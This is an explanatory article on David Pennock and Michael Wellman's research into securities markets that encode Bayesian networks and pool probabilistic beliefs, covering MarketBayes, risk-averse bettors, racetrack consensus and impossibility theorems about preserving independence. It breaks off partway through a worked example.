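# David Pennock and Michael Wellman's early market models of Bayesian inference and consensus belief

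## The question and the tools: Bayesian networks, securities and opinion pools

In a series of papers beginning in 1996, the computer scientists David Pennock and Michael Wellman studied markets as a way of storing and combining probabilities. They started at the University of Michigan, where Wellman supervised Pennock's doctorate. They took the Bayesian network from artificial intelligence and the security from economics. A Bayesian network is a diagram that describes the probabilities of many connected events with comparatively few numbers. A security is a contract that pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Pennock and Wellman wanted to know whether a market designer could use a Bayesian network to decide which securities to offer.

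Both fields face the problem that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of events. If each of $M$ events either happens or doesn't, and a state of the world settles all of them, there are $2^M$ states. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, start with two events, a rise in interest rates and a rise in inflation, which can combine in four ways. Twenty events make 1,048,576 states, and thirty make more than a billion. A joint probability distribution gives each state a probability. Because the probabilities sum to one, the last follows from the others, so a full description takes $2^M - 1$ numbers. By the 1990s, Bayesian networks had largely solved this problem for subjects in which each event depends directly on only a few others.

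In economics the problem arises when people trade risk, as a homeowner does with an insurer. Kenneth Arrow analysed such trade in a 1952 talk in Paris, later published in English as *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (Arrow, 1964). He imagined one security for each state of the world. People trade these securities, then learn the state, and then spend the proceeds on ordinary goods. Arrow proved that, under certain assumptions about preferences, competitive trade in these securities can achieve any optimal sharing of risk. With $S$ states and $C$ commodities, this takes $S + C$ markets, whereas trading a separate claim on every commodity in every state would take $S \times C$. For 1,000 states and 50 commodities, that is 1,050 markets instead of 50,000.

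Arrow's saving does not reduce $S$, the number of states, which is $2^M$ when there are $M$ events. A complete market, one with enough independent securities to trade on every possible state, therefore needs $2^M - 1$ securities. (A dollar in cash is worth the same as one security on every state, so the last security is redundant.) Pennock and Wellman (2000), in *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk*, call this number prohibitive in even modestly complex settings. They propose a structured market, with one security for each entry in a Bayesian network's probability tables. Whether this smaller set of securities can replace a complete market depends on who is trading and what they believe.

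### Aims and sequence of the work

In *Toward a Market Model for Bayesian Inference*, Pennock and Wellman (1996) gave three reasons for wanting such a market. One was to combine the beliefs of people who assign different probabilities to the same event, which statisticians had argued for decades over how to do. Stock prices and racetrack odds already combine beliefs in a sense, but Pennock and Wellman knew of no comprehensive market design for the purpose.

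They also wanted to distribute inference. The information relevant to a question may be spread among several people or programs that cannot send it all to one place because of distance, security or the cost of communication. Prices give them a very compact way to coordinate. The remaining aim was to allocate risk, which under the standard theory requires an unmanageable number of securities. Pennock and Wellman acknowledged that their first paper did not solve these general problems and offered it as a foundation.

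Most of the work appeared at the annual Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). The 1996 paper, presented in Portland, Oregon, turned a Bayesian network into MarketBayes, an economy of artificial consumers and producers. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (Pennock and Wellman, 1997), presented in Providence, modelled bettors who differed in their beliefs and their aversion to risk. In the 1999 paper, presented in Stockholm, Pennock and Wellman left markets aside and examined which features of individual beliefs can be preserved in a group's combined belief. That same year Pennock completed a dissertation at Michigan, *Aggregating probabilistic beliefs* (1999), whose subtitle mentions both strands of the work, market mechanisms and graphical representations.

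Pennock had moved to the NEC Research Institute in Princeton by the summer of 2000, when UAI met at Stanford and the paper on compact markets appeared. The journal article *Graphical Models for Groups* (2005) combined the work on belief with the work on risk.

### Networks of events

Suppose a model has three events: heavy snow tonight, a school closure tomorrow and a delayed flight tomorrow. Snow makes the other two more likely, and nothing else connects them. In a Bayesian network, each event is a node. An arrow runs from a parent to a child when the child's probability depends directly on the parent, and the arrows never form a loop. Here, one arrow runs from snow to the school closure and another from snow to the flight delay. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' outcomes.

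| Event | If it snows | If it does not snow |
|---|---|---|
| Snow (no parent; probability 0.20) | – | – |
| School closes | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Flight delayed | 0.60 | 0.10 |

These five numbers fix all eight states. The probability of snow, a closure and a delay together is 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.60, or 0.084. The general rule, with $\mathrm{pa}(A_k)$ for the parents of event $A_k$, is

$$\Pr(A_1 A_2 \cdots A_M) = \prod_{k=1}^{M} \Pr(A_k \mid \mathrm{pa}(A_k)).$$

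Going from seven numbers to five is a small reduction, but the difference is much larger with more events. For twenty events with at most two parents each, a network needs at most 80 numbers, while the full distribution needs more than a million.

The saving comes from conditional independence. The probability of a flight delay is 20%, but someone who hears that the school has closed should raise it to about 49%, because the closure is evidence of snow. If they already know that it has snowed, the probability of a delay is 60% whether or not the school closes, so the two events, though dependent overall, are independent given snow.

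Markov independence is stricter. It requires one event to be independent of a set of others given all the remaining events in the model. The school and the flight meet this requirement, since snow is the only remaining event. Now suppose that an airport strike unrelated to the weather replaces the school closure, and that the flight is late exactly when there is snow or a strike. Learning that there is no strike leaves the probability of snow at 20%, so snow and the strike are independent. But someone who already knows that the flight is late would conclude from the same news that it snowed, so snow and the strike are not independent given the remaining event.

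A Markov network shows only the stricter kind of independence. Its lines have no arrowheads, and each event is independent of all the others once one knows the outcomes of its direct neighbours. To turn a Bayesian network into a Markov network, one joins any two parents of the same child and removes the arrowheads. This leaves the school example with its two lines but adds a third to the strike example, between snow and the strike, so the drawing no longer shows that those two events are independent.

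A Bayesian network is decomposable if every two parents of the same event are linked. Pennock and Wellman called such networks "moral" in 1996, because linked parents are "married". The school example is decomposable because no event in it has two parents, but the strike example is not. Adding an arrow from snow to the strike would make it decomposable, but the strike's table would need a second entry. This would raise the total from six numbers to seven, as many as the full joint distribution needs. Pennock and Wellman note in their 2000 paper that a decomposable version of a network can be exponentially larger than the original, though it can still be exponentially smaller than the full joint distribution. Every independence that a decomposable network encodes is a Markov independence.

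### Securities, prices and equilibrium

Suppose a security costs 20 cents and pays one dollar if it snows. A buyer gains 80 cents if it snows and loses 20 cents if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about average winnings will buy if they think the probability of snow is above 20% and sell if they think it is below, so one can read the price as a probability.

The economist Robin Hanson had built a proposal for scientific institutions on this reading. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) suggested "idea futures", markets in which scientists and anyone else could bet on disputed claims such as continental drift. In Hanson's example, a price of $3.20 for a contract that pays $10 if it rains on Monday expresses a temporary consensus of 32%. *Idea Futures* (Hanson 1996) dates the proposal to the autumn of 1988. Hanson also raised an early form of Pennock and Wellman's question, remarking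 that traders with only local knowledge could use conditional bets to manage a large "Bayes net" together, but did not work out how.

In their 1997 paper, Pennock and Wellman trace the idea of a market for combining beliefs to Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, who used racetrack betting in a 1959 scheme that took each event's share of the total money bet as its consensus probability. An odd flaw of the scheme is that if two bettors have equal budgets, the one whose probabilities are closer to uniform determines the result.

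A conditional security is refunded if its condition is not met. For example, a contract might pay one dollar if the flight is late, on condition that it snows. If it doesn't snow, the seller returns the price. Suppose this contract costs 60 cents and the plain snow security costs 20 cents. A security that pays one dollar only if it snows and the flight is late should then cost 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 cents, because a trader can reproduce its payoff with other contracts. The trader buys one conditional security for 60 cents and sells 0.6 of a "no snow" security at 80 cents each, which brings in 48 cents and leaves a net cost of 12 cents. If it doesn't snow, the refund exactly covers what the trader owes. If it snows, the trader receives one dollar if the flight is late and nothing if it is on time. At any other price for the combined security, traders could make a riskless profit, or arbitrage.

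Prices are harder to interpret once traders dislike risk. A homeowner may put the chance of a fire at 1% but value an extra dollar after a fire three times as highly as a dollar without one. Multiplying each state's probability by the value of an extra dollar there gives weights of 0.01 × 3 for fire and 0.99 × 1 for no fire. Rescaled to sum to one, these weights are the homeowner's risk-neutral probabilities, and the one for fire is about 2.9%. The homeowner will therefore pay up to about 2.9 cents per unit for a small amount of a security that pays one dollar if there is a fire. An observer who sees only the homeowner's bets can infer the 2.9% but not the 1%.

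How the value of an extra dollar changes with wealth depends on the trader's utility function. Pennock and Wellman mostly use constant absolute risk aversion, which has the formula

$$u(y) = -e^{-cy},$$

where $y$ is money and $c$ measures the dislike of risk. The word "constant" means that aversion to a given gamble does not change with wealth. With $c$ at 0.01 per dollar, a person would pay about 43 dollars to escape a coin toss for 100 dollars, whether that person owned a thousand dollars or a million. Logarithmic utility, another common choice, behaves quite differently: the first owner would pay about 5 dollars and the second about half a cent. The constant form is convenient algebraically, but it is a strong assumption about people whose wealth varies a great deal.

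A market is in equilibrium when the amount traders want to buy equals the amount they want to sell. Suppose two traders have constant absolute risk aversion with $c = 1$, and one believes the probability of snow is 80% while the other believes it is 20%. At a price of 60 cents, the optimist wants to buy about 0.98 securities and the pessimist wants to sell about 1.79, so the price falls. At 50 cents, the optimist wants to buy about 1.39 and the pessimist wants to sell the same amount, so the market is in equilibrium.

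Wellman had already turned this process into software called WALRAS, named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, which he described in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993). Each program in the system submits a bid to an auction, listing how much of a good it would buy or sell at every price. The auction sets the price that balances these bids. Programs revise their bids as other prices change, and the cycle continues until the prices settle, although in some economies they never do. Wellman used the name "market-oriented programming" for the general method of solving an allocation problem by computing the equilibrium of an artificial economy. MarketBayes later ran on WALRAS.

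Economists judge an equilibrium by Pareto optimality, which holds when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. For example, a ski resort loses money in mild winters, and a city loses money clearing snow. If the city buys snow securities from the resort, both can reduce their risk, so an arrangement without that trade is not Pareto optimal. Under standard assumptions, equilibrium in a complete market leaves no such opportunity, though equilibrium in a market without a snow security might.

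An operationally complete market has fewer securities than a complete one, but at equilibrium its actual traders still have no mutually beneficial trades left to make. The extreme case in the 2000 paper is a market with no securities among identical people, who have nothing to gain from trading.

### Opinion pools

There is also a direct way to combine beliefs, without any trade. An opinion pool is a rule that takes several people's probability distributions and returns one. Write $\Pr_i(\omega)$ for person $i$'s probability of state $\omega$, and give each of $N$ people a weight $\alpha_i$ that is zero or more, with the weights summing to one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average:

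$$\Pr_0(\omega) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \Pr_i(\omega).$$

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\Pr_0(\omega) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Pr_i(\omega)^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_{\omega'} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \Pr_i(\omega')^{\alpha_i}}.$$

If two equally weighted forecasters put the chance of snow at 50% and 90%, the linear pool gives 70%. The logarithmic pool takes geometric averages, about 0.671 for snow and 0.224 for no snow, and rescales them to 75% and 25%. The two pools differ more when a forecast is extreme. If one forecaster says 50% and the other says snow is impossible, the linear pool gives 25% and the logarithmic pool gives zero. In the logarithmic pool, any one person with positive weight can veto a state by giving it zero probability.

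In the 1999 paper, Pennock and Wellman also describe a third approach, in which one real or imagined person treats everyone else's opinions as evidence and updates by Bayes's rule. This approach is well grounded in probability theory, but the person needs a joint distribution over all the opinions the others might hold. The two averages need only a set of weights. But applying them directly brings back the original counting problem, because the sum in the logarithmic pool's denominator runs over all $2^M$ states.

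## Economies built so that prices equal probabilities

In their 1996 paper, Pennock and Wellman started with a finished Bayesian network, in which every probability was already known, and built an economy around it. They chose goods and artificial traders so that the equilibrium prices would reproduce those probabilities without a security for every state of the world.

### How MarketBayes works

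The goods in MarketBayes are securities on combinations of events. For every event in the network, the designer creates one security for each joint outcome of the event and its parents, and another for each joint outcome of the parents alone. In the snow example, there would be a security on snow with a closed school, but none on a closed school with a late flight, since neither event is a parent of the other. One additional good pays a dollar whatever happens. Its price is always one, and all other prices are measured in units of it.

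Consumers, which are programs that trade securities, encode the probability tables. Suppose a table gives $\Pr(a_2 \mid a_1) = k$. Then $\Pr(a_1a_2) = k\Pr(a_1)$, so the security on $a_1a_2$ should cost $k$ times as much as the security on $a_1$. The designer adds a consumer that starts with equal amounts of both securities and values $a_1a_2$ at about $k$ times $a_1$. If $a_1a_2$ costs more than $k$ times as much as $a_1$, the consumer sells some of it and buys $a_1$, which pushes the price ratio back towards $k$.

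The consumer's utility function has a constant elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily the consumer swaps one good for the other when their relative price changes. With $x_1$ for its holding of $a_1a_2$ and $x_2$ for its holding of $a_1$, the function is

$$u(x_1,x_2) = \left(k\,x_1^{r} + x_2^{r}\right)^{1/r}, \qquad r = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

A consumer that has spent its budget as well as it can gets the same extra utility from the last dollar spent on each good. Writing $\langle a \rangle$ for the price of the security on $a$, this condition works out as

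$$\frac{\langle a_1a_2\rangle}{\langle a_1\rangle} = k\left(\frac{x_2}{x_1}\right)^{1/\sigma}.$$

The ratio is exactly $k$ when the two holdings are equal. But if trading leaves the consumer with twice as much of $a_1$ as of $a_1a_2$, the ratio is 19% too high at an elasticity $\sigma$ of 4, and 1.4% too high at 50. For unequal holdings, the error approaches zero only as $\sigma$ approaches infinity. Even then, the consumer must keep some of both goods, because it can't hold a price down once it has nothing left to sell.

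In the limit the function becomes linear, $kx_1 + x_2$. Pennock and Wellman rejected the linear form because a linear consumer spends its whole budget on whichever good looks cheap and switches completely when the price ratio crosses $k$. These jumps make it hard to reach an equilibrium through gradual bidding. Pennock and Wellman also wrote that an economy with two linear consumers whose values of $k$ differ would have no equilibrium. That is too strong if holdings can't be negative, as their model requires, because one consumer can run out of a good while the other sets the price.

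Producers keep prices consistent with the laws of probability. For instance, a producer can turn one security on $a_1$ into a pair, one on $a_1a_2$ and one on $a_1$ without $a_2$, or turn the pair back into the single security. The pair pays the same as the single security in every state. If their prices differed, the producer could make unlimited profits by converting the cheaper side into the more expensive one, so in any equilibrium the prices are equal and the producer makes no profit.

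### Theorems and a conjecture

Pennock and Wellman proved that, for any Bayesian network, the network's probabilities are equilibrium prices in the economy of consumers. At those prices, each consumer faces its ratio $k$ and wants exactly what it already holds, so nobody trades and supply equals demand. This result doesn't require a large elasticity.

Pennock and Wellman proved that, for decomposable networks, there is no second equilibrium with the wrong prices, which would have made the construction much less useful. The proof uses producers and the limit of unbounded elasticity, and works through the network from parents to children. Consumers first fix the price of an event that has no parents relative to the sure dollar. For each later event, producers add up prices already settled to find the price of each combination of its parents, and consumers then fix the prices that involve the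 event itself.

The addition works only if all the parents already appear together in some earlier security, which they always do when they are linked. In the strike example, snow and the strike are unlinked parents of the late flight. The economy has a security on "snow and strike", but no trader keeps its price equal to the product of the two separate prices. Adding an arrow between snow and the strike supplies the missing table entries and the consumers that go with them.

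Neither theorem shows that bidding will reach the equilibrium. Pennock and Wellman conjectured that the WALRAS bidding process converges for a broad class of these economies. They mentioned but did not present a proof for networks in which every two events are linked, but such a network takes as many numbers to specify as the full joint distribution.

### The four-event economy

Their worked example has four events. The event $a_1$ is a parent of $a_2$, both are parents of $a_3$, and $a_3$ is the only parent of $a_4$. The tables give $a_1$ a probability of 0.4, and $a_2$ a probability of 0.2 if $a_1$ happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. The probabilities for $a_3$ are in the third column below.

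| Outcome of $a_1$ and $a_2$ | Price | Probability of $a_3$ | Price with $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.0088 |
| Only $a_2$ happens | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.0396 |
| Only $a_1$ happens | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.1056 |
| Neither happens | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.1848 |

A producer keeps the price of $a_3$ equal to the sum of the last column, 0.3388. The probability of $a_4$ is 0.25 if $a_3$ happens, so the security on both should cost 0.0847. The probability of $a_4$ is 0.85 if $a_3$ doesn't happen, so the security on $a_4$ without $a_3$ should cost about 0.562.

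The economy has 18 consumers, one for each table entry and one for its complement, and two producers. Pennock and Wellman gave every consumer 10 units of each of its two goods and an elasticity of 50, then ran the economy on WALRAS. The prices settled within 0.001 of the correct probabilities.

This small economy needs 21 goods to describe 16 states, more than a market with one security per state. With more events, the same method can use far fewer goods than states. For a chain of 20 events, each the parent of the next, it gives 115 goods for 1,048,576 states.

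MarketBayes therefore works as a way of storing a distribution, but it is less convincing as a model of a market. Its consumers end up with the goods they started with, and each conditional probability comes from a single consumer whose preferences the designer has set, so there are no differing opinions to combine. Some inference also remains to be done once the prices are known. For example, the probability of $a_1$ given $a_3$ still has to be calculated as (0.0088 + 0.1056) / 0.3388, or about 34%. Another producer could do the addition, but Pennock and Wellman conceded that conditional probabilities like this one might need new kinds of trader or a calculation outside the market. They regarded their main contribution as showing that such an economy can exist.

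### Bettors with beliefs of their own

In 1997, Pennock and Wellman replaced the specially built consumers with people who have beliefs about events and preferences about money. Each person has constant absolute risk aversion, with coefficient $c$, and takes prices as given. There are no budgets, so only risk aversion limits the size of a bet.

Someone who buys $x$ securities on event $A$ at price $p$ gains $(1-p)x$ if $A$ happens and loses $px$ if it doesn't. (A negative $x$ is a sale.) Expected utility is therefore

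$$U(x) = -\Pr(A)\,e^{-c(1-p)x} - \bigl(1-\Pr(A)\bigr)\,e^{cpx}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best amount to buy:

$$x = \frac{1}{c}\ln\left(\frac{(1-p)\Pr(A)}{p\,(1-\Pr(A))}\right).$$

The fraction is the person's odds on $A$ divided by the odds that the price implies. If the two odds match, the logarithm is zero and the person doesn't bet. Halving $c$ doubles the bet.

In equilibrium these amounts sum to zero over all $N$ people. Solving for the price gives

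$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \ln\frac{\Pr_i(A)}{1-\Pr_i(A)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1/c_i}{\sum_j 1/c_j}.$$

This is the logarithmic pool, in which each person's weight is their risk tolerance, $1/c$, divided by the group's total. Suppose two people with $c = 1$ put the probability of $A$ at 0.5 and 0.8. Their odds are 1 and 4, whose geometric mean is 2, so the price is 2/3. At that price, the first person sells 0.693 securities to the second.

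Together, the two behave towards outsiders like one person who believes the probability is 2/3 and has a $c$ of 0.5. Pennock and Wellman proved that any number of people with constant absolute risk aversion who trade a single security also behave like one person. Because their risk tolerances add, the group is always less risk-averse than any of its members.

The analysis gets harder with several securities. Someone who thinks two events are independent can decide on each bet separately. But if they think $B$ makes $A$ more likely, holding securities on $B$ reduces their demand for securities on $A$, because both bets would tend to lose together. In 1997 Pennock and Wellman had a price formula, again a logarithmic pool, for two events that can't both happen, but they had none for events in general. They had not yet connected the betting model to a network.

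### Whose opinion counts

Pennock and Wellman presented their formula partly as an answer to the statistician Simon French, who objected in a 1985 survey that opinion pools rely on weights nobody has defined in practical terms. French wrote that calling one expert twice as good as another is "a figure of speech, not an arithmetic statement". In the betting model, the weights follow from how people behave when they take risks, so nobody has to choose them.

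That makes the weights less arbitrary, but they don't measure expertise. If the doubter in the example becomes four times as tolerant of risk, the price falls from 66.7 to 56.9 cents, although neither person has learned anything. Pennock and Wellman suggested that low risk aversion reflects confidence in one's beliefs. But in their formula, $c$ describes a person's attitude to money and would be the same for a bet on a subject the person knew nothing about.

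The same difficulty appears in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017), which treats each trader's belief as a noisy signal of the truth. If all traders are equally risk-averse, the effective number of independent signals in the price equals the number of traders. As one trader becomes much less risk-averse than the others, the effective number falls towards one, however many traders there are.

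Under logarithmic utility, the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, and a correct bet increases the bettor's wealth and therefore their weight. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves that wealth moves among such bettors exactly as Bayes's rule would revise the probability that each is right. If the two people in the example had equal wealth and logarithmic utility, the price would be 0.65. If $A$ then happened, the believer's share of their combined wealth would rise from 50% to about 62%. Under constant absolute risk aversion, wealth has no effect on betting, so a long record of losses wouldn't reduce anyone's weight.

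Wealth is an imperfect measure of knowledge. *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (2012), which tests a simulated market of this kind, notes that an expert who is certain and wrong bets everything, loses it, and can no longer take part.

The 1997 model also assumes that people don't learn from prices. The doubter sees a price of 2/3, which is evidence that somebody disagrees, and still thinks the probability is 0.5. Pennock and Wellman replied in a footnote that the beliefs in their formulas could be read as the ones people hold after seeing the prices. The algebra is still correct under that reading, but the formula no longer explains how the group got from its original opinions to the price. In a dissertation announcement, Pennock (2000) described later extensions in which people do learn from prices. In the simulated market of *An Empirical Comparison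 of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions*, each expert's final belief is halfway between the original belief and the price. This makes the bets smaller but doesn't change the price, because the wealth-weighted average of the beliefs stays the same.

### Budgets at the racetrack

In Eisenberg and Gale's racetrack scheme, risk-neutral bettors have different budgets. Each bets the whole budget on the horse with the best expected return, which is the bettor's probability for the horse divided by that horse's share of all the money bet. In equilibrium, nobody wants to move a bet. Brown and Lin (2012), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, set out the conditions for this equilibrium and note that Eisenberg and Gale proved its shares are unique.

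When two agents have equal budgets and believe $A$ has probability 0.5 and 0.8, the price of $A$ is 0.5. The agent with the higher belief bets its whole budget on $A$, and the other bets its whole budget against it. Raising the higher belief almost to 1 does not change the bets or the price (last column).

| Bettors | Price, beliefs 0.5 and 0.8 | Price, beliefs 0.5 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant absolute risk aversion, equal $c$ | 0.667 | 0.909 |
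| Logarithmic utility, equal wealth | 0.650 | 0.745 |
| No risk aversion, equal budgets | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Pennock and Wellman blamed this result on the arbitrary budgets. The middle row suggests they were only partly right, since the bettors there are also limited by their equal wealth, yet the price still responds to both beliefs. The result comes from combining a budget with indifference to risk, which makes people bet everything they have even when they disagree only slightly with the price.

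The distortion persists even with a larger crowd. Brown and Lin modelled an endless line of bettors who each stake one dollar after seeing the current odds. They proved that the share of money bet on each outcome converges to an Eisenberg-Gale equilibrium, which in general differs from the average belief. For example, if beliefs about a favourite follow a distribution with density $2q$ between 0 and 1, the average is 0.667 but the equilibrium price is 0.618. This offers one explanation for why people at real racetracks bet too little on favourites and too much on outsiders.

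Freeman and Pennock (2018) point out in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* that racetrack odds are nevertheless fairly accurate in practice. They also proved that, under a mild condition on the reported beliefs, the parimutuel consensus mechanism is the only betting scheme with a certain set of six desirable properties, including that the organiser never loses money and that nobody gains by betting under several names.

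### Machine learning markets

Storkey's *Machine Learning Markets* (2011) uses the same kind of economy to combine statistical models. Each trader is a program with a probability distribution and a utility function. Logarithmic utility gives the linear pool, weighted by wealth, and exponential utility gives the logarithmic pool. Programs with different utility functions can trade in one market, which then produces a combination between these two pools.

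Storkey derived a weighted median of the beliefs as the equilibrium price for traders who don't mind risk but can't go into debt. This can't be right in general, because these traders bet like Eisenberg and Gale's. A median price would put equal amounts of money on the two sides, but a dollar buys more of the cheaper contract, so the sides balance only when the price is one half. In the favourite example above, the median belief is 0.707, well above the equilibrium price.

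Storkey also found a way back to graphical models. Suppose one trader has a complete distribution $P_0$ over the states. Every other trader accepts the market's prices except on a few events, where trader $i$ multiplies the price of each state $\omega$ by a correction $F_i(\omega)$ and rescales. If all of them have exponential utility, the equilibrium prices satisfy

$$p(\omega) \propto P_0(\omega)\prod_i F_i(\omega).$$

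The prices in such a market can therefore represent any distribution that is a product of factors, each involving only a few events. Each consumer in MarketBayes similarly held one conditional probability, but Storkey's specialists have beliefs and bet on them. The specialists also take a risk that the consumers didn't, since they rely on other people's prices for everything outside their specialty.

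This version needs a security for every state. Storkey's smaller market has only one security per event and finds its prices by message passing. Each trader recalculates its holdings when prices change, and the new holdings lead to new prices. The computation stays manageable if each trader has opinions about only a few events. But the prices give only the probability of each event separately, so they don't determine the whole joint distribution.

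### Reading beliefs from real prices

Researchers who use real market prices as probabilities still face the problem of weights. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of economic forecasts on the betting exchange Kalshi, lists the conditions for a price to equal the probability of an event: traders must be indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs, and the market must be competitive, busy and free of fees. Because real markets don't meet these conditions, the study treats prices as a mixture of beliefs, attitudes to risk and the mechanics of trading.

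*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) starts from a simpler demand rule, in which each trader buys in proportion to the gap between belief and price. The price is then an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how strongly each trader responds to that gap. Pennock and Wellman's demand formula reduces to this rule when disagreements are small, with weights again proportional to risk tolerance. The study also finds that people who choose to trade differ greatly from voters as a whole on every characteristic it observes, so even a perfect average of traders' beliefs could be a poor estimate of voters' beliefs.

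On many platforms, people trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it after each trade. *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents* extends the 1997 result to this setting. With a standard logarithmic pricing rule and traders who have constant absolute risk aversion, the market maker's price again behaves like a logarithmic pool.

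Hassoun (2026), in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, tried instead to recover beliefs from prices. When a trader with constant absolute risk aversion makes a small trade, it moves the log odds of the price a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards the log odds of the trader's belief. This fraction is the trader's risk tolerance divided by the market maker's liquidity setting, which determines how many securities it takes to move the price. If the price rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the implied belief is 69%. If $\kappa$ is 0.25, the same rise implies a belief of about 84%.

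The answer therefore depends heavily on $\kappa$, which Hassoun has to estimate from the same prices. A price may move slowly because $\kappa$ is small or because beliefs are changing slowly, and Hassoun can't tell which from prices alone without assumptions about how beliefs change. Hassoun applied the method to Polymarket, a large betting platform, relying on an estimate that about 70% of its volume was trade with an automated market maker. Another chapter of the same thesis infers beliefs from Polymarket's order book, the list of traders' offers to one another, so it relies on a different account of how prices form there.

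## Proofs about what a group's combined belief can preserve

In the 1997 betting model, the equilibrium price was a logarithmic pool of the bettors' beliefs. The designer of such a market needs to know whether independencies that all the traders accept will also hold in the prices. In their 1999 paper, Pennock and Wellman studied this question for opinion pools in general.

Pennock and Wellman proved that when several people's beliefs are described by Bayesian networks with the same arrows but different probabilities, no reasonable pooling rule can guarantee that the group's network will have those arrows too. Most earlier proposals for combining networks had assumed that it should.

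### Two people and two events

In their first example, two people agree that events $A_1$ and $A_2$ are independent. One gives both events a probability of 0.5, while the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights, the two pools are as follows:

| State | First person | Second person | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 | 0.367 |
| Only $A_1$ happens | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 | 0.300 |
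| Only $A_2$ happens | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Neither happens | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 | 0.150 |

In the linear pool, $A_1$ has a probability of 0.65 and $A_2$ a probability of 0.55. Their product is 0.3575, but the probability that both happen is 0.365, so the events are no longer independent. (The paper prints 0.41 instead of 0.285 for "only $A_1$", which would make the column add up to 1.125. The conclusion stands with the correct number.)

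The linear pool behaves as if a coin toss had decided which person is right. The second person thinks both events are more likely, so $A_1$ happening is evidence for that person's view and raises the probability of $A_2$ from 0.55 to about 0.56. The pool's probability that both events happen is 0.365, while the product of its separate probabilities is 0.3575. For two equally weighted people, this gap is a quarter of the product of their disagreements about the two events, or 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.1. It disappears only if they agree on the probability of at least one event.

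The logarithmic pool keeps the two events independent. Each person's probability for a state is a factor for $A_1$ times a factor for $A_2$, and a weighted geometric average of such products has the same form. With only two events, this holds whatever the probabilities are.

### The first impossibility theorem

With three or more events, Pennock and Wellman showed that no pooling rule can meet all four of these conditions:

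- Event independence preservation: if everyone considers two of the modelled events independent, they are independent in the pool.
- Proportional dependence on states: the pool gives each state a weight that depends only on people's probabilities for that state, then rescales the weights to sum to one.
- Unanimity: if everyone has the same distribution, the pool returns it.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's distribution is always the result.

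Pennock and Wellman adapted the proof from a 1987 argument by Christian Genest and Carl Wagner. Let $x_i$ be person $i$'s probability that only $A_3$ happens, and $y_i$ the probability that none of the events happens. One can choose the other six probabilities so that $A_1$ and $A_2$ are independent and the six depend only on the sum $x_i + y_i$. Each person can then move probability between these two states without changing the sum. This makes $A_3$ more or less likely but leaves $A_1$ and $A_2$ independent for everyone.

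Now let $g$ be the function that gives each state its weight in the pool, and write $x$ and $y$ for the lists of everyone's $x_i$ and $y_i$. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the total weights of the states with both $A_1$ and $A_2$, with $A_1$ but not $A_2$, and with $A_2$ but not $A_1$. For the pool to keep $A_1$ and $A_2$ independent, it must satisfy

$$a\,\bigl(g(x) + g(y)\bigr) = b\,c.$$

Moving probability between the special states doesn't change $a$, $b$ or $c$, so it can't change $g(x) + g(y)$. Therefore $g$ must be a weighted sum of the individual probabilities plus a constant. The square roots in an equally weighted logarithmic pool of two people fail this test because the total weight of the two states generally changes when the people's opinions differ. The total stays the same if they agree, for example if both people's probabilities for the two states change from 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.19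 and 0.01.

 If only one of them makes that change, for example, the total falls from 0.20 to about 0.17.

Unanimity then removes the constant and makes the weights add up to one, which leaves the linear pool. But the linear pool fails even with two events, unless one person, a dictator, has all the weight.

Each condition is necessary for the result. Without independence preservation, the linear and logarithmic pools both qualify. Without unanimity, a rule could give all states the same probability regardless of anyone's beliefs, which makes all the events independent. Without non-dictatorship, a rule could always return one person's beliefs.

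More rules are possible if proportional dependence is dropped. For example, a group of three or more could adopt whichever member's distribution is closest to the group's average. This would preserve every independence the members agree on, because the result is always some member's own belief, and no member's distribution would be chosen every time. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, described several ways to preserve the independencies that matter in a particular case, instead of seeking one rule that covers every possible set of opinions.

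Genest and Wagner's original theorem doesn't assume unanimity, but it requires a rule to preserve every agreed independence, including those between elaborate combinations of events. Pennock and Wellman required a rule to preserve only the agreed independencies among the events in the model. They also found that the conflict comes entirely from agreed independencies that, for at least one person, no longer hold once some other events are known.

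### Two causes with a shared effect

The simplest such case is a pair of independent causes with a common effect, like the snow and the strike that can each delay a flight. Suppose two people agree that the causes $A_1$ and $A_2$ are independent and each have probability 0.5. One person gives the effect $A_3$ a probability of 0.9 if both causes happen and 0.1 otherwise, while the other always gives it 0.1.

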